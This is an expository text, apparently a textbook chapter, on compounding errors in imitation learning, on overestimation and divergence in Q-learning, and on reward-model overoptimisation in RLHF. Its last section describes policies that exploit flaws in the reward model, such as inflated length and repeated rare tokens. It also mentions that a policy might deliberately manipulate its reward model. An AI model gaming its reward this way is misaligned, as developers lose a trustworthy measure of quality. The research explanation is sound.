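Doubling the task from 10 to 20 steps nearly quadruples the cost in the middle column. By 100 steps the growth has slowed, because most runs have already failed.

This pattern can persist even when the model partly recovers from its errors. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Given the correct previous item, the model errs with probability ε. When it uses its own previous output instead, an error makes later outputs wrong until a second error happens to cancel it. For ε = 1% and 100 items, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes.

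### Labelling the learner's own states

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

Only the source of the states has changed; the loss is the same and there is still no reward. In Super Tux Kart, with one lap of training data (about 1,000 examples) per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15. In Super Mario Bros., on stages about 4,250 units long, the DAgger policy travelled 2,980 units on average, and 3,030 when the expert made some of the decisions in the early rounds. The cloned policy stopped improving well below both distances.

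Ross and colleagues also tested handwriting recognition, reading each word letter by letter. A model that read each letter separately got 82% of them right. A model that also received the previous letter, and was always given the correct one during training, got 83.6%. DAgger, which gave the model its own earlier guesses as input during training, raised accuracy to 85.5%. The gain is modest, probably because most of the input is the image of the letter, which earlier mistakes don't change.

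To see why the growth becomes linear, let u be the largest extra cost of a single wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Begin with a run in which the expert makes all T decisions. Hand the first decision to the learner, then the first two, and so on until the learner makes them all. Handing over decision t matters only if the learner disagrees with the expert in the state that the learner's earlier actions have led to, and it then adds at most u. So

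extra cost ≤ uTε

where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states. If u is 1, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps costs at most 1. If the expert needs a few steps to repair the damage and u is 5, it costs at most 5. But if one wrong action drives the car off a cliff, u is about T and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger helps most where the expert could have recovered.

The two values of ε also measure different things, and the second can be much harder to make small. Ross and colleagues proved that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one trained policy has an error rate on the states it visits that is close to the best single policy's error rate on all the states collected. If no policy in the class can imitate the expert in all those states, both error rates stay high. The method also needs an expert who is available throughout training and can give good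 advice in situations the expert would never have got into.

### When log loss removes the dependence on length

For years the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the problem comes from analysing cloning with a loss that counts disagreements step by step. Practitioners mostly use log loss, which is the cross-entropy loss summed over the steps. The sum of the log-probabilities of the actions equals the log-probability of the whole run, apart from terms the policy does not affect. Minimising log loss therefore fits the distribution of complete runs.

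This changes the argument at its weakest point. Take the chance that a run contains any disagreement at all between learner and expert. Up to the first disagreement both policies pass through the same states, so this chance is the same whether the learner or the expert is acting. An error measured on the expert's runs thus carries over to the learner's runs without an extra factor of T. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, Foster and colleagues obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

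lost reward ≤ 8R log( 2|Π| / δ ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward for a run, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 14% of R, whether a run has 10 steps or 10,000.

The T²ε bound is still correct, but it takes ε, the error rate per step, as given. With log loss, that rate can fall as demonstrations get longer, because each one contains more labelled steps. If the rate stayed at 1%, a model would finish only about 37% of its 100-step runs without a mistake.

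The result requires the expert to be one of the candidate policies. The policy also has to use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does, because otherwise log |Π| grows with T. The total reward has to stay fixed as runs get longer. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, R equals T and the loss grows linearly. If the expert also acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed with these per-step rewards can grow as T² again, even for methods like DAgger.

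Foster and colleagues tested this with imitators that had the same network architecture as the expert, to satisfy the first condition. For a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, with total reward normalised, longer runs did not noticeably increase the gap to the expert. The gap did grow with length in a task that involved closing a string of open brackets in the right order. Longer strings required a more complex expert, which made the learning problem itself harder.

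They also proved that, under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can improve on log-loss cloning for every class of policies. Such a method can still do better on particular problems. In one of their examples, the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger learns the correction from a few episodes, while cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the first action. The kart experiment was also outside the theorem's conditions, because a human's steering is very unlikely to be a linear function of a few hundred pixels.

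### Experts the model cannot represent

Next-token prediction is behaviour cloning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the training text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block et al., 2025) studies what happens when no model in the class can reproduce the expert exactly. This is the realistic case for a network of limited size trained on internet text or a small model copying a large one.

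In a made-up example, model A matches the expert perfectly on 999 of 1,000 prompts and is badly wrong on the last, where every token of the reply adds 4 to the log loss. Averaged over prompts, that is 0.004 per token. Model B is slightly wrong on every prompt and adds 0.003 per token. B has the lower average log loss, but over a 500-token reply its deviations add up to a KL divergence of 1.5 on every prompt, while A is still perfect on nearly all of them.

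Rohatgi and colleagues measure the gap between two distributions over whole sequences by the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√p − √q)², which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. If the best model in the class is at distance ε², log loss can select one at a distance of order ε²T, where T is the number of tokens. Ignoring constant factors, a distance of 0.001 becomes 0.5 over 500 tokens. They prove that every method that minimises a sum of per-token losses has this factor of T in the worst case. The result also covers some methods that train on the learner's own states. However, the proof uses an example in which the best model's error is exponentially small, so it does not establish how much the error grows in ordinary language models.

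The training data contain enough information to avoid the problem. A method that compares candidate models on whole sequences keeps the factor constant, but it is impractical to compute. For a simplified class of language models, Rohatgi and colleagues showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can remove most of the growth with length. With a vocabulary of two tokens, extra computation can still reduce the factor from T to T/K for any fixed K.

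### Continuous actions

Robots add a difficulty because their actions are real numbers, such as torques. A cloned policy can come within a thousandth of the expert's torque and never match it exactly. Under a loss that counts disagreements, its error rate is then 100%, which makes the bounds above useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when any disturbance to the system dies away by itself and the expert is smooth and predictable. For any smooth imitator whose random noise does not depend on the state, there are cases where the error in use exceeds the achievable training error by a factor proportional to 1.05^T, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. The value of 1.05^T is about 130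 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other one, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a system, ordinary cloning drifted far off course, and even random inputs eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

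Several common practices in robotics avoid this lower bound, such as committing to a short sequence of actions at a time and using diffusion policies, which use the state to turn noise into actions. Both reduced the drift in the simulation. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states also prevent it, even with plain cloning. If the system itself is unstable, though, no method that learns from expert demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

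### From exposure bias to on-policy distillation

Language models choose from a finite set of tokens, so the exponential result does not apply to them directly. They do have the older problem, which language-model researchers call exposure bias. In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from correct preceding text that someone else wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes.

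On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea here. Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, to match a larger or better-trained one, the teacher. In the on-policy version the student writes the reply, and the teacher computes how probable each of the student's tokens was, given everything before it. Each token then receives the advantage

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

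If the student gave a token probability 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the advantage is −3.0 and the token becomes less likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.90, the advantage is +0.41. The average advantage over the student's samples is the negative of the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher, so raising it pulls the student towards the teacher in the states that the student reaches.

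In *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, a student model answers a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were only arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher gives its lowest scores where the student starts to go wrong. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer follows naturally from the preceding text. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the whole reply a single low score.

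For the main experiment, Thinking Machines first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 400,000 prompts with replies from a stronger model. The fine-tuned model scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts with four samples each, raised the score to 70%. By extrapolation, supervised fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation used 9 times less compute, or 30 times less if the compute for generating the teacher's replies is included. The ten-point gain amounts to only three of the 30 problems.

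The post also quotes a direct comparison by Qwen's developers, who started both methods from a model trained on a teacher's replies. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher's replies | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation instead | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

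The student did better with a tenth of the GPU time, 1,800 hours. But training it this way requires a stronger, already trained teacher, which reinforcement learning does not need.

Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable" because a student can score well only by writing what the teacher would probably write. That rules out many of the tricks that work on a reward model, but it also rewards the student for copying the teacher's faults. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved as the student, and its version from before that training as the teacher. The student fell back almost exactly to its earlier level. When they replaced the teacher with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell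 to about the same level as in the first run. A teacher's higher test score therefore doesn't guarantee that its token-by-token preferences will help the student. Teachers that had gone through further reinforcement learning produced much larger gains.

Li and colleagues also found that the teacher's scores become less reliable further into the student's reply, and that training becomes unstable at late tokens first. The errors that grow with length are now the teacher's, because it has to judge text that continues from the student's mistakes. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) points out that a model that can solve a problem from scratch may still give poor guidance halfway through another model's faulty attempt, and proposes training the teacher to continue from such attempts. Li and colleagues got some failing runs to work by starting with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's replies,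 which brought the student's habits closer to the teacher's.

### Choosing the data and choosing the signal

These methods differ in two respects that the usual contrast between supervised and reinforcement learning runs together.

| Method | Who acts in the training data | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert | The expert's action at each step |
| DAgger | Mostly the learner | The expert's action at each step |
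| On-policy distillation | Learner | The teacher's score for each token |
| Reinforcement learning on replies | Learner | Usually one reward per reply |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Whoever produced the recorded data | Recorded rewards |

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) likewise treats the student's states, the teacher's information and the way of updating the policy as separate parts of a method. For an agent that uses tools, the states can be divided further into the history of earlier actions and results, and the action the agent is now writing. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) compares training in which the teacher produced both the history and the current action with training in which the student produced both. The teacher supplies the token probabilities in either case. On-policy data may have other benefits, such as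 less forgetting of old skills, which also need to be distinguished from the effect of having a reward.

DAgger removes much of the compounding of errors without using any reward. Offline reinforcement learning has rewards but cannot try new actions. It is subject to the same exponential lower bound as cloning, and further errors arise when it builds value estimates on other estimates. Simchowitz and colleagues' proof of the bound holds even if the learner knows the cost of every state and action, because the learner still doesn't know how the system will respond in states the expert never visited.

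## Value estimates that are too high in Q-learning

A reinforcement learner can also estimate how good each action is and take the one with the highest estimate. These estimates contain errors, and picking the highest favours actions whose errors are positive. The highest estimate can therefore be too high on average, even when the errors average zero.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. A reward that arrives k steps later counts for γ^k of its size, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. Q-learning updates its estimates after every step:

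Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, α is the step size, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), includes the learner's estimate of later rewards. Researchers call this use of one estimate to train another bootstrapping.

### The highest of ten noisy estimates

Suppose the next state has ten actions, all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. That average would be 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with 100.

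Bootstrapping passes this bias on to earlier states. Let b be the bias that each maximum adds, and B the amount by which Q-values are already too high. A new target is then too high by γ(B + b). The values stop rising when B = γ(B + b), which gives

B = γb / (1 − γ) = 99b for γ = 0.99

With b = 1.54, the learner estimates a value of about 152 for actions whose true value is zero. This calculation assumes that new errors of the same size enter at every step and that all actions have equal true values in every state, so the overestimate is usually smaller in real tasks.

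Regression with the same noise is much more accurate. Given ten noisy measurements of a quantity whose true value is 0, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average. This prediction is right on average because regression doesn't select the largest measurement, and it is typically off by 0.32, or by 0.03 with 1,000 measurements. Averaging many maxima only gives a more precise estimate of 1.54, rather than of the true value, 0. More data helps Q-learning if it makes the individual estimates more accurate. If each of the ten estimates is an average of 100 measurements, the bias falls to 0.15, which can still build up to about 15.

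In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) identified this effect as a major reason why Q-learning failed with neural networks. If the errors are uniformly distributed between −ε and +ε and n actions are tied, each maximum is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, before discounting. They considered a task with a reward of 1 at a distant goal, where values should rise with every step towards it. Neighbouring values differ so little that a small bias can reverse their order. For a path of 60 steps with five actions per state, their worst-case analysis predicts failure once ε exceeds about 0.009, whatever the discount factor. In one version of their robot simulation, the learned values were often 10 or more above their targets, although no true value could exceed 1.

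If every value were too high by the same amount, the learner would still choose the right actions. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) reports a roulette experiment in which the bias is uneven. The player can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away for a reward of $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Walking away ends the game, so no later maximum inflates its value of $0, and a player who followed these estimates would keep betting.

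The learner in that experiment stored each value separately in a table. With a table and unlimited experience, Q-learning provably reaches the correct values, so the bias would eventually have disappeared. Q-learning has no such guarantee when it uses a neural network that cannot represent the values exactly.

### Estimated and actual returns on Atari games

The deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play many Atari video games from the screen image. It stores past moves in a replay memory and trains on random samples of them. It also computes its targets with a target network, a copy of the main network that stays fixed for thousands of steps between updates.

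van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, compared DQN's value estimates with the discounted rewards that the trained agent went on to collect. The estimates were too high in all 49 games they tested. The games themselves were deterministic, so the errors came from learning and not from random rewards.

They also proved that overestimation doesn't require random errors. If m actions have equal true values, and the errors in their estimates average zero and have a mean square of C > 0, the highest estimate is at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high. In one demonstration, they fitted a curve to exact values for each of ten equally good actions, leaving out different points for each action. The highest of the ten estimates was above the true value almost everywhere.

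In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its value estimates rose sharply. In Pong, it played optimally despite slightly overestimating its values. Estimates that are too high are therefore a sign that the policy may be poor, but how much they harm it depends on which actions they favour.

### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and trains them on separate experience. To update Q₁, it finds the action that Q₁ ranks highest in the next state and uses Q₂'s value for that action:

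target for Q₁ = r + γ Q₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a)

The update for Q₂ swaps the roles. In the example with ten worthless actions, Q₁ still overestimates the action it selects. But Q₂'s error on that action is independent of the selection, so Q₂'s estimate averages 0.

The method can make values too low when the actions' true values differ. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, with the same standard normal errors. The worse action has the higher Q₁ estimate about 24% of the time, and its Q₂ estimate averages its true value of 0. The target therefore averages 0.76, although the best action is worth 1.

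| Actions in the next state | True maximum | Q-learning's average | Double Q-learning's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten worth 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 0 |
| One worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.76 |

van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to DQN with almost no extra computation. In their Double DQN, the current network chooses the action and the target network values it. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. Asterix rose from 70% to 180%, though some games got worse, and Centipede fell from 63% to 21%.

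In Double DQN, the target network is an older copy of the network that chooses actions, so the two share many errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of Q-values that share a network except for their output layers. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved play in 47.

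Two fully separate networks reduced overestimation further and often made the values too low. They still beat Double DQN overall, but by less than the partly shared version did, so the least biased values did not produce the best play. When the two networks also trained on separate stored experience, play got substantially worse. Separating the estimates removes errors they share, but each then learns from less data or without benefiting from the other's training.

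### How bootstrapping can diverge

Q-learning has another problem, which does not require a maximum. Sutton and Barto's textbook gives the name "deadly triad" to three ingredients that can make value estimates grow without limit when they occur together:

- Function approximation: the values share parameters, so changing one value changes others.
- Bootstrapping: the targets contain the learner's own estimates.
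- Off-policy data: the learner updates states in different proportions from those in which the policy it is evaluating would visit them.

A simplified version of an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy has two states and one parameter, w. The learner estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. The first state leads to the second, where the run ends. Every reward is 0, so the correct value of w is 0.

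Now update only the first state. Its target is γ × 2w, so each update changes w by

α(2γw − w) = α(2γ − 1)w

If γ is above 0.5, this moves w further from 0. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, every update multiplies w by 1.098, so an initial value of 1 grows to about 11,500 after 100 updates. Each update moves w toward its target of 1.98w, but raising w by 0.1 raises the target by 0.198.

Removing any one of the three ingredients fixes this example. If the learner stores the two values separately, updating the first doesn't change the second, and a few updates of the second would bring it to 0. If it trains on the actual total reward instead of an estimate, the target is 0 and w shrinks. If it follows the policy, it also updates the second state once per run. That changes w by −4αw, which outweighs the +0.98αw from the first state.

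In supervised learning with fixed labels, the targets do not move as the learner's predictions change. *Reinforcement Learning* attributes the divergence to bootstrapping methods typically not minimising any fixed objective. In the two-state example, using a small step size or a target network slows the growth but does not stop it.

DQN has all three ingredients but still works, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits replay and target networks with making it stable enough in practice. To measure how often it becomes unstable, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained 336 variants on each of 57 Atari games, with three runs for each variant and game. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so true values had to lie between −100 and 100.

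Value estimates did not grow without limit in any run, but they passed 100 at some point in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning targets. They often rose above a million and then came back down. The share passing 100 fell to 33% when the target network chose the action and the current network valued it, a method that reduces overestimation but still bootstraps from a moving network. Using the target network to value the action was more stable. Overestimation and moving targets therefore both seem to contribute. Waiting several steps before bootstrapping also helped. Contrary to what the researchers expected, larger networks made unrealistic values more common.

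### Long tasks

Even without divergence, small errors can add up along a long chain of estimates. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with a task called combination-lock. The learner moves through a row of states, each with two actions. The right action moves it forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. It receives a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the goal, and rewards are not discounted.

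They trained one version of DQN that bootstraps after every step and another that adds up 64 actual rewards first. With 4,096 states, information from the goal has to pass through about 4,096 estimates in the first version and 64 in the second. If each estimate added the same bias b, the total bias at the start would be about 4,096b in the first version and 64b in the second.

As the row grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step version's performance fell faster. Its Q-values were also much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the end. Yet both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, so the training error gave little sign that the values were wrong. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

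Park and colleagues then trained four standard offline methods on up to a billion recorded steps from simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None solved all four tasks. One method did better on many tasks when it bootstrapped less often, with the same network size. But two of the methods, including a form of behaviour cloning, do not learn values by bootstrapping, so bootstrapping cannot explain all the failures. The researchers partly attribute the failures to the difficulty of learning which action suits a distant goal. Splitting the policy into subgoals and short-term actions helped on some tasks.

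Seohong Park's essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025) concludes that current Q-learning does not readily scale to problems needing more than roughly 100 meaningful decisions. Errors in Q-learning compound in the training targets. Park contrasts this with next-token prediction, whose targets are not biased in this way. A language model's mistakes can still compound when it continues its own text.

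Adding up more rewards before bootstrapping shortens the chain by a constant factor, as Park acknowledges, but it can make good moves look bad. If a recorded run contains a blunder 30 steps after a good move, a 64-step target counts the blunder against that move, while a one-step target can use the value of a better continuation. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reply to this line of work, argues that shortening the horizon can irreversibly discard information, so that in some problems no algorithm can make it safe, though it accepts that shortening the horizon often helps in practice.

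### Language-model training without a value network

PPO also trains a second network, called a value network. Its estimates have errors too, but they lack Q-learning's built-in upward bias because its training doesn't take a maximum over actions. If training uses the estimates only as a baseline, their errors make the gradient noisier without changing its average. If training also bootstraps from them, the errors can push the policy in the wrong direction.

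GRPO replaces this network with the average score of a group of replies. Each score is for a complete reply, so this removes the network's errors and the chain of estimates built on them. If half of a policy's replies are correct, the average over 64 of them is typically off by about 0.06 and is as likely to be too low as too high.

The method needs many fresh replies. Park points out that language models can generate these easily, whereas collecting the same number of attempts with a physical robot could take months. Long tasks make each attempt require more computation for language models too. *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to learned values to learn more from the data. Dropping the value network also doesn't correct errors in the scores themselves.

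## Summaries and chat replies optimised against a reward model

To fine-tune a language model on human preferences, developers have people judge a limited number of replies and fit a reward model to those judgements by supervised learning. The reward model scores the replies that the policy samples during reinforcement learning, because there are too many for people to read. Its mistakes may be rare on the replies that people judged, but reinforcement learning moves the policy towards high-scoring replies, which may be quite different from the judged ones.

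### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Annotators usually see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that their choice depends on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A difference of 0 means a 50% chance of preferring A, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises

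loss = −E[ log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ) ]

This is the cross-entropy loss with two classes. If the reward model scores one reply at 2.0 and the other at 1.0, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator preferred the first and 1.31 when the annotator preferred the second. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, so developers choose the zero point after training.

Random mistakes by annotators affect a reward model much as they affect an image classifier. If people would prefer A to B 90% of the time, but a quarter of the recorded choices are flipped at random, A wins 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the recorded comparisons. With enough data, the learned difference in reward shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85, but A still scores higher. A systematic error, however, can change which reply scores higher. If annotators favour long replies, the reward model learns to reward length,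 and a policy can easily raise its score by writing longer replies.

### Summaries that improved and then got worse

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons and trained reward models and policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They took care over the labels, and annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

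The policy started as a model fine-tuned on summaries written by the posters themselves. PPO then maximised the reward model's score minus a KL penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model. The penalty preserved variety and kept the summaries similar to those used to train the reward model.

People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did even better, although part of its advantage came from longer summaries. After adjusting for length, people still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time.

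The reward model did well on some difficult tests. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When annotators improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

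To test how far they could optimise against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version of theirs, using different KL penalties. As they loosened the penalty, people at first liked the summaries more, then less, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. This is called overoptimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

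Quality also peaked when summaries were optimised against ROUGE, a fixed formula that measures word overlap with a reference summary, but it did so sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models. ROUGE matched annotators' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the policy trained on feedback. The reward models still matched people's preferences 62% of the time on the policy's summaries. A score's accuracy thus depends on the outputs it ranks, and training changes those outputs.

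### A reward model in place of the human judges

Tracing these curves precisely takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies to a broad range of instructions, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and measure its gold score at any point.

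They optimised in two ways. The first was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The second was best-of-n selection, which samples n replies from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n involves no training, but it still changes the distribution of outputs. If u is the share of ordinary samples that a reply outscores, the winner's u has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of this density gives

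KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from its starting value of 0, closely followed

best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

Here a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. In both formulas a sets the initial gain and b sets how quickly errors eat into it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks:

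| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | a / (2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a² / (4b) | b e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain all gone at d = | a / b | e^(a/b) |

The worked example uses made-up constants of a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, and a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
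|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 148 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | out of reach | 0.90 |
| 50 | | | 0.77 |
| 100 | | | 0.39 |
| 150 | | | −0.01 |

With these constants, best-of-n peaks at a KL of 4 and reinforcement learning at about 20. By a KL of 150, reinforcement learning has lost everything it gained. The proxy score keeps rising throughout (in the experiments, roughly in proportion to d at high KL), so a developer who saw only that score would have no reason to stop optimising.

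Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold for very small d, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

The same KL represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. Reinforcement learning moves much further in KL for a given gain, partly because some changes to a policy increase its KL without affecting either score. The methods look more alike in a plot of the gold score against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

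These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on gold. With n = 100, it selected a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on gold. With n = 30,000, it selected a description of a pothole, which scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on gold. The gold model rated the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle. The gold model has errors too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture the gap between labels and what people really want.

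### Why random errors alone would not make the true reward fall

Picking the highest proxy score favours replies whose errors are positive, the same selection effect that inflates the highest Q-value. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean 0, then among replies with proxy score s

average gold reward = s × Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) )

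If the two variances are equal, replies with a proxy score of 2 have an average gold reward of 1, and replies with a proxy score of 4 have an average of 2. The average gold reward is only half the proxy score, but it still rises as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must cause the observed fall, either a different kind of noise or a relationship between the scores that changes as the outputs change.

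They think the second is mainly responsible. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where extra words help. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. In the terms used for labels, random error reduces the benefit of optimisation, and an exploitable error can make optimisation harmful.

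Overoptimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. A model that overfits does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy can score well on new prompts too, because the measure is wrong. Besides long and confident-sounding replies, the textbook mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model's training gave those tokens high scores.

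Developers can look for the problem without a gold model. In an experiment the textbook describes, Bai and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised the policy against one model and tested it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This check can find errors peculiar to one reward model, but if the annotators in both halves favoured long replies, both models would reward length and the check would miss it.

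### Larger reward models, larger policies and KL penalties

Larger proxy reward models were harder to overoptimise. In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, a stayed about the same as the proxy grew, while b fell smoothly. The peak is very sensitive to b. In the worked curve, lowering b by a tenth, from 0.20 to 0.18, would move the peak from a KL of 20 to 35 and raise its height from 0.90 to 1.07.

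More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and the researchers warned that a policy that could deliberately manipulate its reward model might not follow these laws.

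Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty let a policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL, but not a higher gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the initial policy, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. They warned that this result could depend on their training settings. The textbook, in contrast, states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL, although training may need more steps to reach that KL.

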